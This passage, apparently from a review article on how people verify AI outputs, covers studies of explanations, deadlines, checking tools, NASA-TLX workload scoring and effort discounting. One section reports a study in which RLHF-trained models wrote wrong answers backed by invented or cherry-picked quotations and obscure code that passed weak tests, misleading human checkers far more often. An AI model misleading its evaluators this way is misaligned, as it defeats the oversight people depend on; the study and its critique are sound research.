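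People given explanations also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, rating their trust at an average of 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people given the full article. But the groups did not differ in how much they trusted the article, passages or explanation they were given. The researchers suggest that people who accept more answers conclude that the AI is accurate, and then check less critically. Participants rated their trust only at the end, so the data can't show whether trust led them to accept answers or the reverse.

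The results also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, who accepted far more of these answers than either other group. An incorrect item in a list is harder to notice, and finding it may require reading several parts of the article. The researchers explored this difference after seeing the main results, so it needs a separate test.

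Retrieved passages caused the opposite but milder problem. People who read them accepted too few answers and, by the calculation above, rejected about 16% of the correct ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the three paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them. A search for relevant paragraphs may well miss one item in a list of threats, which would give a careful reader good reason to doubt a correct answer.

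### What the free-pace times leave out

The times in the table cover only correct judgments, so they exclude cases where someone quickly accepted a wrong answer. By the same calculation, about 85% of the correct judgments made with explanations were acceptances of right answers, compared with 74% of those made with the full article. If accepting is faster than rejecting, this difference explains some of the apparent time saving.

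The time per answer also depends on how many questions there are about each article. Someone who had opened the article to check the first answer could use what they had read for the next four. Checking against the full article would probably have looked slower if there had been only one question about it, and might have looked faster than reading 20 explanations if there had been 20 questions.

Excluding judgments made with little checking also affects the results. Irons and colleagues removed a person's judgments on an article if they had not opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five answers. They also removed articles that took less than 30 seconds. This makes sense when comparing sources, because people who ignore a source can't show its effect. But not everyone checks AI results, as the survey by Kelley and colleagues showed, so a study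 of people who did check will underestimate how many errors get through when checking is optional.

The break-even calculation that Lijo uses can combine time and errors. Per 100 answers, readers given the explanation spent about 34 fewer minutes than readers given the full article but accepted about 10 more wrong answers. The explanation therefore saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than about 3.4 minutes to deal with later. (These readers also rejected about five fewer correct answers, which would raise that limit somewhat.) Compared with the full-article group, readers given retrieved passages spent about 21 fewer minutes per 100 answers and accepted two fewer wrong answers, but rejected about five more correct ones. The passages save time overall if each false rejection adds less than about four minutes, for instance because the reader opens the full article for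 a second look. Both groups also rated the work as less demanding than the full-article group did.

### Deadlines: wrong answers before and after RLHF

Some studies set a deadline for checking, so participants don't choose when to stop. The best known is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to catch. People judged outputs from the same models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each one.

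The study used two tasks. In the question task, people saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's choice with an argument for it. They had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they saw a problem and a program that a model had written for it. They had 10 minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

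The question passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or very roughly 3,750 words. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, one passage takes about 16 minutes. People could read less than a fifth of a typical passage within the deadline, so they had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. Other studies set even shorter deadlines. The prover-verifier experiment, for example, gave people 45 seconds to judge a solution to a mathematics problem.

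The researchers tried two reward models for the question task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare the answers of two models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

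| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general preference reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| False acceptance rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Time-limited accuracy before RLHF | 57.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| Time-limited accuracy after RLHF | 41.5% | 51.8% | 54.3% |
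| Change in share of outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The false acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general one and 18.3 for programs. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the increase. The models were barely more accurate after RLHF.

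With the task-specific reward, people's accuracy after RLHF was worse than chance, partly because of how their answers were scored. People stated how confident they were that the model was right, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as acceptance and everything else as rejection, so answering "not sure" for a correct output counted as an error.

The deadline kept checking time nearly constant, as intended. On questions, people used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent an average of 540 seconds before RLHF and 558 after, out of 600 allowed. They had little time left to add, so any extra difficulty in checking had to show up as more errors. Without a deadline, some people might have stayed as accurate by taking longer, and the study would have had to report changes in both time and accuracy.

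### Ability and acceptance in the deadline study

Readers can also use the published figures to examine whether people had become more willing to accept any output or worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If people had only become more willing to accept outputs, they would have accepted more correct ones as well as more wrong ones, unless they already accepted nearly all the correct ones.

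These estimates assume that the share of correct outputs stayed the same. Each additional output accepted per hundred raises the acceptance rate by one point, and it raises the error rate by one point if the output is wrong or lowers it by one point if the output is correct. For programs, acceptance rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so practically all the additional acceptances must have been wrong programs. For questions with the general reward, acceptance rose by 9.4 points and errors by 7.4, so people accepted about eight more wrong outputs per hundred and one more correct one. With the task-specific reward, they accepted about 11 more wrong outputs per hundred and about five fewer correct ones.

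These figures are rough, but they suggest a different problem from the one in the CSIRO study. The AI explanations in that study lowered people's threshold for accepting outputs but left their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones largely unchanged. People were worse at telling them apart when the outputs came from a model trained with RLHF. For programs, d′ fell by about 0.5, assuming people accepted correct programs as often as before.

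Participants' comments help to explain the change. Before RLHF, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen quotations that people found convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). People who could not follow the code had to rely on tests, and the tests they wrote were too simple. In one example, a program passed all four of a participant's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Participants wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before, so the higher error rate did not come from a lack of effort.

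### Objections to the deadline study

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that the effect may come largely from faults in the training. They accept that optimising for human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original study shows how much this happens under normal conditions.

They raise three main points about the training:

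- In the question task, the reward model never saw the passage. It could not tell whether an argument was true and could reward only how convincing it sounded.
- The model in training saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o, asked to compare the cut passages with the originals, judged that 86% to 89% of the cut ones did not contain enough to settle the question. The model could therefore do little except guess and then argue well.
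- In the programming task, the training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the question task with the general reward. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave both it and the reward model the full passage, and asked for reasoning before the answer. The model's own accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the changed instructions may therefore explain part of the difference.

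In their reply, the original researchers say they made the reward flawed on purpose, to imitate people who cannot read a long source in the time available. They also point out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. The critics respond that the original paper does not mention these choices and describes its training as standard.

The objections concern how the models came to write misleading outputs, and do not undermine the measurements of how people judged them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-offs explained most of the effect for programs. The models, Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, are also small and several generations behind current systems. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often RLHF misleads people today, but better evidence that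 the same people, under the same deadline, can accept one set of wrong outputs around 20 percentage points more often than another.

### A limited number of checks

Judging an output as right or wrong makes sense for a short answer or a program, but a long report may contain dozens of claims, most of them true, and the reader has to decide which to verify. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *U-Lens* by giving people five checks for each text.

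The participants were 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. They imagined preparing background material for a group assignment and had to verify an AI-written biography, account of an event or scientific explanation before passing it to a teammate. For each check, they picked a statement and could open a Wikipedia page, ask one of two language models, rely on their own knowledge or postpone judgment. They then recorded a verdict. At the end, they wrote a note for the teammate.

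Each participant did the task twice, on different texts. In one condition, each sentence had a label estimating its factual support as low, medium or high. In the other, participants used U-Lens, which ranks specific phrases by how doubtful they are, explains what may be wrong with them and suggests how to check them. Both conditions used the same estimates of factual support, which came from signals such as the probability the model had assigned to its own words.

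| Average per text | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 28.8 min | 22.3 min |
| Time per check, from choosing an action to saving the verdict | 3.52 min | 2.65 min |
| Checks spent on statements without an error (out of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of verdicts on checked statements | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The shorter checks account for about 4.4 of the 6.5 minutes saved on the whole task. Participants said U-Lens made it clearer what was in doubt. For example, one participant noticed that a sentence about someone's legal career contained separate claims about the city, the firm and the number of firms, and that each needed its own check.

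U-Lens also changed which statements people checked. About a third of the checks made with sentence labels were on error-free statements, compared with almost none of those made with U-Lens. A deadline study with short answers could not have shown this difference, because the researchers would have chosen what people judged.

The accuracy figures are hard to compare because participants could choose which statements to check. Almost every statement they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so calling all of them wrong would have been right about 97% of the time. With sentence labels, the same strategy would have scored 65%. The participants' scores of 72.5% and 62.5% therefore come from tests of different difficulty, even though the texts were similar. The 10-point difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out either a large benefit or none.

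The sample may have been smaller than it appears. If 18 people averaged 1.75 wasted checks each, they would have made a total of 31.5 checks, which is impossible. That average and the two accuracy figures all fit 16 people, so the researchers probably left two participants out of these calculations.

The study's outcome measures do not include how many errors remained in the text, which is what a teammate would most want to know. Participants had five checks, so they could verify at most five statements, and a reader who follows the system's list may miss errors that are not on it. Six participants worried that U-Lens broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Another said that U-Lens could add work when there was no hurry, because they would be tempted to look through everything it had left unmarked. To compare such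 tools properly, researchers would need to know all the errors in each text in advance and count how many remained at the end.

### Deadlines, pay, expertise and the share of errors

None of these three studies varied the deadline, pay, participants' expertise or share of errors, so the differences between their results can't show how much each factor matters. But signal detection theory and the details of the studies give some idea.

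Testing people with a single deadline shows how accurately they check an output in that time, but not how their accuracy changes with more or less time. Two outputs may seem equally hard to check in 3 minutes but very different in 15, if comparing them carefully with the source helps with only one of them. In the question task, groups of three to five people produced the correct answers without a time limit, so the questions were answerable with enough time. To find out how much time was enough, Wen and colleagues would have had to give different people different deadlines for the same outputs.

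Irons and colleagues paid $12 an hour. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, they paid $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $4 for one given with 75% confidence. Incorrect verdicts earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone who had no idea whether a program was correct could therefore expect (9 + 1)/2 = $5 by guessing with full confidence, compared with $2 for answering "unsure". The researchers intended to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the stated confidence as true probabilities.

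Pay also affects the threshold for accepting. Both of the deadline tasks paid the same for rejecting a wrong output as for accepting a correct one, so people did best by accepting whenever they thought the output more likely right than wrong. At work, one mistake may cost much more than the other. If a false acceptance costs C_A and a false rejection costs C_R, and p is the probability that the output is right, accepting makes sense only when

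p > C_A / (C_A + C_R).

If a wrong refund costs nine times as much as rewriting a correct draft, a manager should accept a draft only when at least 90% sure it is correct. The same manager could have a much higher false acceptance rate in an experiment that pays equally for accepting a correct draft and rejecting a wrong one than in the shop.

**Expertise.** Knowledge of the subject makes it easier to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, and experience of a system's mistakes can change how readily someone accepts its outputs. Irons and colleagues tested members of the public on articles for general readers, and note that professional data curators might be less inclined to accept the explanations. Wen and colleagues selected people more strictly. They hired 45 people for the question task and 20 for the programming task, gave them practice and feedback, and kept 35 for the first and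 10 for the second. They dropped, among others, people who agreed blindly with the model's arguments. False acceptance would probably have been higher without this selection.

About 30% of the answers in the CSIRO study were wrong, as were about half of the main set of outputs in the deadline study. Mei and colleagues avoided texts that were almost flawless or full of mistakes. Researchers need plenty of errors, because with 15 verdicts per person and an error rate of 2%, most participants would never see one. But people who rarely see errors have good reason to accept outputs more readily.

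Signal detection theory predicts how large this effect could be. Take a reader with a d′ of 1.9, close to the CSIRO averages, who knows the share of wrong outputs and sets the threshold that gives the highest accuracy:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | False acceptance rate | Wrong outputs accepted per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 8.6 |
| 30% | 31% | 9.2 |
| 5% | 73% | 3.6 |

The reader's ability is the same in every row. When only 5% of outputs are wrong, most doubts are false alarms, so the reader is most accurate overall when they ignore all but their strongest doubts. Fewer errors get through in total, but the reader catches a much smaller share of the errors present. A false acceptance rate from an experiment with many planted errors may therefore greatly underestimate the rate in a workplace where the AI is usually right.

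Planted errors may also differ from the ones that AI systems make unprompted. The model in the CSIRO study had answered all 15 questions correctly and produced wrong answers only because the researchers asked for them. A planted error such as swapping camera traps for drones gives a reader who has the article something definite to look for. An unprompted error might be a correct figure attached to the wrong year, or a recommendation slightly stronger than the one in the source. People could find such errors harder to catch, however quickly or slowly they check.

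## Measuring mental workload

Times and error counts can't show whether a manager found a refund draft easy to check or had to concentrate hard throughout. Researchers usually ask people how demanding the work was, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) questionnaire. They can also look for behavioural or physical signs of effort, or find out how much money people would give up to avoid a task.

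### How NASA-TLX works

NASA-TLX grew out of research on pilots and other people who operate complex machines. In 1988, Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, reviewed 16 experiments in which people had rated ten factors related to workload. The tasks ranged from simple mental exercises to simulated flights. The final questionnaire has six scales:

- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, remembering and searching the task required
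- **Physical demand:** how much physical activity it required
- **Temporal demand:** how hurried the pace felt
- **Performance:** how successful the person thinks they were
- **Effort:** how hard they had to work to do as well as they did
- **Frustration:** how insecure, irritated or stressed they felt

People rate each scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. Higher ratings always mean more workload, so Performance runs from perfect (0) to failure (100).

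They also compare the scales two at a time and pick the one that matters more to workload. Six scales make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight, so the six weights add up to 15. If rᵢ is the rating on scale i and wᵢ is its weight, then

weighted workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

Suppose a manager has just checked a batch of refund drafts:

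| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 860 |

The weighted score is 860 / 15 ≈ 57. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average, known as the raw score, which here is 270 / 6 = 45. More than half of the gap comes from physical demand, which has a sixth of the weight in the raw score but none in the weighted score because this manager never picked it.

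The weights account for differences in what people mean by workload. A second manager might give identical ratings but care most about performance (weight 5) and frustration (4), followed by mental demand (3), effort (2) and temporal demand (1). That manager's weighted score would be about 48. According to NASA's manual, weighted scores vary substantially less from person to person than ratings on a single workload scale. Whether the weights improve on the raw score is less clear. Some comparisons found the raw score more sensitive to differences between tasks, some found it less sensitive, and others found the two about equally sensitive.

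### Different versions, different scores

Studies of AI tools often change the questionnaire. Irons and colleagues kept four scales and dropped physical and temporal demand as irrelevant to checking AI answers. Participants answered on a slider from 0 to 20. The average score was 11.6 for people who checked against the full article, 9.7 for those given retrieved passages and 9.5 for those given an AI explanation. The full-article group's score was significantly higher than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

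The published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 3 points within each group, which is larger than the gap of about 2 points between the full-article group's average and the others. One person's score is therefore weak evidence of which kind of help they had, and the researchers needed groups of 54 to detect the difference reliably.

In *Prompt-with-Me*, Li, Sergeyuk and Izadi (2025) used all six scales, from 0 to 100, to test a tool that helps programmers store and reuse prompts for language models. The 11 participants had an average raw score of 21. On the same range, the full-article group in the CSIRO study would score 58. The two studies asked different questions and neither group had tried the other's task, so these scores don't establish that checking answers against an article is almost three times as demanding as managing prompts.

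Other studies have used shorter scales. In *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five researchers compared a standard PDF reader with one that shows AI summaries of each section, and rated their workload on scales from "very low" to "very high", with "average" in the middle. *Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links* (Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues, 2026) used seven-point scales to test a reading tool that connects figures in a paper with the relevant text. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) instead used sliders from 0 to 100 to study how people react to slow answers.

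| Study | People | Scales | Range | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | 162 | 4 | 0–20 | One average |
| Li and colleagues | 11 | 6 | 0–100 | Each scale and the average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 6 | 1–5 | Each scale |
| Hwang and colleagues | 18 | 6 | 1–7 | Each scale |
| Tan and colleagues | 240 | 6 | 0–100 | Each scale |

Ratings from any range are easy to convert to 0–100. For example, a 3 on a five-point scale becomes (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) × 100 = 50. But the conversion does not correct for differences in which questions were asked or in the direction of the Performance scale. Tan and colleagues asked how successful people had been and treated a high rating as success, the reverse of the original scale. Zhang and colleagues did the same.

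Ratings from one study show how much these choices matter. Tan and colleagues published the range of group averages for each scale. The midpoints of these ranges are 54 for mental demand, 23 for physical demand, 30 for temporal demand, 87 for success, 65 for effort and 14 for frustration. The table shows four overall scores calculated from these midpoints.

| | All six scales | The four scales in the CSIRO study |
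|---|---|---|
| Success reversed, so that 87 becomes 13 | 33 | 37 |
| Success left as it is | 46 | 55 |

The same answers can therefore produce scores from 33 to 55. Failing to reverse the success rating is a mistake, because it makes people who feel they did well appear to have had a higher workload. But a reader who sees only an overall score may not be able to tell whether the researchers reversed the success rating.

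Researchers have not agreed on a score at which workload becomes high. Li and colleagues describe their average of 21 as a light load, but it falls in the "medium" band (10 to 29) of the scale they cite for interpreting scores. With only 11 participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 32, which extends into the "somewhat high" band. The study had no comparison group, so its score can't show whether the tool made the work easier or harder.

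### Noticed delays without a difference in workload

Tan and colleagues tested whether waiting for an AI system changes how people experience their work. They presented the experiment in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Participants used GPT-4o for three short writing tasks, such as inventing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds between sending a request and seeing the first word of the answer.

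Depending on the type of task, 24% to 29% of people noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 61% to 73% at 9 seconds and 80% to 83% at 20 seconds. Yet none of the six workload scales, including those for frustration and hurry, differed significantly between the groups.

Waiting may have added little work. People sent five or six requests on average, so the 20-second delays added up to just under two minutes in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and described its effect, about 45% said it made little or no difference and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. Only 7% described it as frustrating, stressful or disruptive.

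The questionnaire was also poorly suited to detecting a small effect. Participants filled it in once, after all three tasks, and its questions were about the tasks, not the waiting. Each person had experienced only one delay, so they had nothing to compare it with. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably, but could have missed a smaller one.

The wait did affect responses to other questions in the same survey. On a seven-point scale, people who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for those who waited 9 or 20 seconds. The 2-second group also found the answers slightly less useful than the 9-second group did. The delay thus changed what people thought of the answers without measurably changing how hard they found the work. The researchers varied only the wait, so this result doesn't show whether NASA-TLX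 would detect a difference between an easy answer and a difficult one.

Hwang and colleagues gave 18 students 25 minutes to read a research paper and answer ten questions about it. Half read the paper with clickable points in the figures and 116 highlighted phrases linked to AI-written descriptions, and half read it without these additions. The group with the additions gave significantly better answers, but the groups did not differ significantly on any workload scale or in the time they took.

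The additions may still have required extra effort from readers. The researchers also ran equivalence tests to check whether the data could rule out a difference large enough to matter, and they could not rule one out on any of the six scales. With nine people in each group, even a substantial difference in workload could have gone undetected.

In the interviews, five of the nine students with the ordinary paper described time pressure as a central concern, compared with one of the nine with the linked version, yet the two groups rated time pressure similarly. With groups this small, the difference in the interviews could be chance, but it is a reason to ask people what they found difficult as well as how difficult the task was.

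### What the combined score hides

NASA-TLX averages ratings of several different things: mental, physical and temporal demand describe the task, effort describes what the person put into it, performance is an outcome and frustration is a feeling. A manager who worked hard on a draft without getting annoyed could get the same score as one who gave up quickly in irritation. Without an independent definition of workload, there is no way to decide which of them the score describes correctly, and workload is defined only as the combined score on the six questions.

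The Performance scale causes a problem when people check AI outputs, because a reader who misses an error usually doesn't know it. In the CSIRO study, all three groups were about equally confident in their verdicts (4.1 to 4.2 out of 5), although people with AI explanations missed far more errors. For example, a manager who accepts a wrong draft might rate Performance at 10, close to perfect, but would rate it at 70 after learning of the mistake. The 60-point difference lowers the raw score by 60 / 6 = 10 points on the full six-scale questionnaire, or by 15 points on a four-scale version.

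Ratings also depend on people remembering how they felt. A rating at the end of a 25-minute session combines easy and hard moments, and someone may forget that a paragraph was confusing once they have understood it. People also judge the task by their own standards, so an accountant and a new manager could both call a refund table "average" and mean different things.

The main argument for NASA-TLX is that it takes little effort to use and works for nearly any task. Millisecond's *NASA Task Load Index (NASATLX)*, a ready-made version for computer experiments, takes about a minute. If researchers randomly assign people to two outputs and ask everyone the same questions, differences in personal standards should roughly cancel out between the groups. The questionnaire can then detect a large enough difference, as it did between the full article and the two shorter kinds of help in the CSIRO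 study. Reporting each scale separately also shows whether an output was demanding or merely annoying, and lets readers ignore the Performance scale.

### Simpler and more specific questions

A single question about mental effort is even quicker. Educational psychologists often use a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high" effort. A manager could answer it after every draft with little interruption, so the ratings would rely less on memory and show whether effort rises over a long session. But a single rating can't distinguish effort from time pressure, and people may interpret the question differently. NASA also found that ratings on a single scale vary more between people, which suggests that a study would need more participants.

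Neither approach separates the difficulty of the refund policy from the difficulty of the draft. Some questionnaires try to separate the two by asking about the complexity of the subject and, in other questions, about extraneous load, such as unclear explanations or a layout that makes information hard to find. Extraneous load is closer to what an author can change. However, these questionnaires were designed for lessons, and a reader struggling with a difficult passage may not know whether to blame the subject or the writing.

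A well-designed comparison can isolate extraneous load without special questions. If readers are randomly assigned one of two drafts of a policy, and both drafts contain the same rule and exceptions, the policy is equally complex for both groups. Any systematic difference in effort must therefore come from the presentation. The comparison no longer isolates extraneous load if one draft also omits an exception or adds a useful example.

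### A second task

Researchers can also measure how much attention people have left while they work. In a dual-task experiment, participants read an output and press a key whenever they hear a tone. Suppose they take 0.4 seconds to respond when they have nothing else to do, 0.5 seconds while reading the clear refund draft and 0.65 seconds while reading the muddled one. The slower responses suggest that the muddled draft takes up more of their attention.

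Timing readers' responses to tones while they check a draft records effort as it happens, without relying on their memory or their idea of "high" workload. But the tones also change the task. Readers may lose their place, or ignore the tones to concentrate on the draft. If one person responds to the tones more slowly and another makes more checking mistakes, they have divided their attention differently, so their response times alone are not comparable. Researchers therefore have to measure performance on each task alone and on both together. The interruptions also make the method a poor choice for estimating how long the same check would take at work.

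### Pupil size and brain activity

Pupils widen slightly when people think hard, and many eye trackers record pupil size along with gaze, so researchers can follow effort from moment to moment without asking readers about it. But light affects the pupils much more than thinking does. A page with more white space is brighter than one full of dark text, so a change of formatting could alter pupil size even if both pages were equally easy to read. Researchers therefore have to match the brightness of the pages and of the room. Excitement and tiredness also affect the pupils.

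Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people hold more in working memory, slow theta waves often become stronger at the front of the head, and slightly faster alpha waves often become weaker towards the back. The signal changes within a fraction of a second, but blinking, clenching the jaw or moving the head can obscure it. Patterns also differ between people, so researchers usually record each person during easy and hard tasks first. Like pupil size, EEG can suggest that someone is working harder, but it can't distinguish checking a claim from trying to understand a badly written sentence.

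These methods are rare in research on AI tools at work. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviewed 39 peer-reviewed studies published up to December 2024. None used EEG, heart monitoring or any other biomedical sensor to measure mental effort. One used eye tracking to measure how long programmers spent reading documentation, and six used NASA-TLX to compare conditions. Thirty-five relied at least partly on surveys, interviews or other self-reports, often with questions the researchers wrote themselves.

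Self-reports are much easier to collect in an ordinary office, but almost all of these studies' findings about programmers' mental effort depend on what the programmers noticed and were willing to report. The review can't show whether sensors have become more common since 2024.

### How much pay people give up to avoid a task

Effort discounting measures effort by how much money a person will give up to avoid it. For example, a researcher might offer a manager $2 to check the muddled refund draft or $1 to check the clear one. If the manager chooses the muddled draft, the researcher raises the offer for the clear draft to $1.50. If the manager then chooses the clear draft, the offer falls to $1.25, and the steps keep shrinking until neither option seems better. If that happens at $1.30, the manager is giving up 70 cents to avoid the muddled draft.

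A difference of 70 cents is easier to interpret than a difference of 12 points on a questionnaire, because researchers can compare it with wages or the cost of an error. But the muddled draft may take more time as well as more concentration, so the 70 cents covers both unless the researcher keeps the time equal. People who need money more will also accept more effort for the same amount. And the payment has to depend on reaching the right verdict, because otherwise the manager could accept both drafts unread and would have no reason to pay to avoid either.

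*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used this method to study when people check an AI's suggestions. In five studies with 731 participants in total, people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They could solve the maze themselves, check the suggestion or accept it unchecked. The researchers argue that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain.

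This is the same trade-off between trusting and verifying as in Kuhle's model of scientific publishing, except that people who make a mistake here lose only the reward for a correct answer. If the reward is $1, the AI is wrong 20% of the time and checking always leads to the right answer, people should check when they would pay less than 20 cents to avoid the effort. They should check more often if the reward rises or if checking becomes easier.

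The experiments broadly support this account. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they had an explanation, presumably because checking it was much less work than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. In a study with 114 people, higher pay for correct answers also led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions.

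The last study, with 76 people, used effort discounting to measure how much people valued the explanations. They valued an explanation more when it was easy to understand and when the maze was hard. This matches how people behaved in the other four studies, which is useful evidence that the method measures something that affects whether people check the AI's output.

These results may differ from those of the CSIRO study, where explanations made people accept more wrong answers, because the explanations there were harder to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations often fail to help because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task alone. People given an AI explanation in the CSIRO study did not have the full article, so they could judge whether the explanation sounded right but could not compare it with the source. In a maze, anybody can confirm the exit.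 An explanation of a refund policy is closer to the maze if it points to the relevant line of the policy, and closer to the CSIRO explanations if it only restates the rule confidently.

### Low workload and unchecked errors

Low reported workload can mean that an output was easy to check, or that the reader hardly checked it. In the CSIRO study, people with retrieved passages reported a workload of 9.7 out of 20 and people with AI explanations reported 9.5, but those with explanations were about three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. A developer who looked only at the workload scores would miss this difference.

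People may also save effort by deciding in advance how far to trust a system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest that people rarely think carefully about each AI recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow one. The researchers tested designs that push people to think before accepting a suggestion, such as making them wait for it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer correct ones, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Choosing the design that people find most pleasant or effortless could therefore lead them to miss more errors.

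Making an output easier to check can raise reported workload. Suppose a correct verdict pays $1, the AI is wrong 20% of the time, and checking a muddled draft takes effort worth 30 cents to a manager. The manager accepts the draft unread and reports almost no workload. If a clearer draft halves the effort to 15 cents, checking becomes worthwhile, so the manager checks it and reports more workload. The clearer draft will then look more demanding unless the researchers also record whether people opened the refund policy and how many wrong drafts they accepted.

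## How length and formatting affect readers

People tend to assume that additions such as the history, table and summary in the longer refund draft add reading time, persuade readers more and help them check the answer. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because an addition can make readers more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

### Extra length and extra time

The most direct way to test the first claim is to give people explanations of different sizes and time their responses.

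Before chatbots were common, researchers at Harvard and Google studied which kinds of complexity in a system's explanation most slow people down. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), participants checked whether a system's output fit its stated reasons. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), participants also predicted the system's output and worked out whether a changed circumstance would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people for the 2019 paper's six experiments, of whom 367 passed the screening.

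The explanations were sets of rules about what aliens like to eat or which medicines they need, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. For example, an alien that is calm, or grumpy on a rainy day, might want dairy or vegetables. The table shows how much each change to the rules added to the average response time.

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
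| One more item in each rule's outcome | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| Defining the concepts separately instead of writing them out in the rules | 7.9 s | 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. New concepts and separate definitions had statistically significant effects for both food and medicine, but repetition had no significant effect for either. Extra lines had a significant effect for only one of the two, and the paper's text and results table disagree about which.

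Lage and colleagues had expected separate definitions to save time, but they suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. An AI answer that introduces its own categories or abbreviations might slow readers in the same way, though the exact times for alien diets won't apply to ordinary prose.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably slowed down to avoid making more mistakes.

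Cekini and colleagues predict that readers spend slightly more time per word on the shorter AI rewrites, so cutting words doesn't reduce reading time proportionally. The total still falls when the cuts are large enough.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that, in real conversations with an AI tutor, each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion and about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. If 60% of students would otherwise have shown understanding, about 55% would after the longer reply. However, the study did not vary reply length experimentally, and the tutor may have written more to students who were already struggling. Replies that made the idea concrete were associated with better understanding, even after the researchers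 accounted for length.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found no consistent link between length and difficulty in conversations about finance. Among answers with long words and sentences, the longer ones were associated with less misunderstanding, perhaps because the additional text explained some of the difficult parts. The researchers also suggest that even simple sentences can be demanding when there are many of them.

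### Longer explanations and confidence

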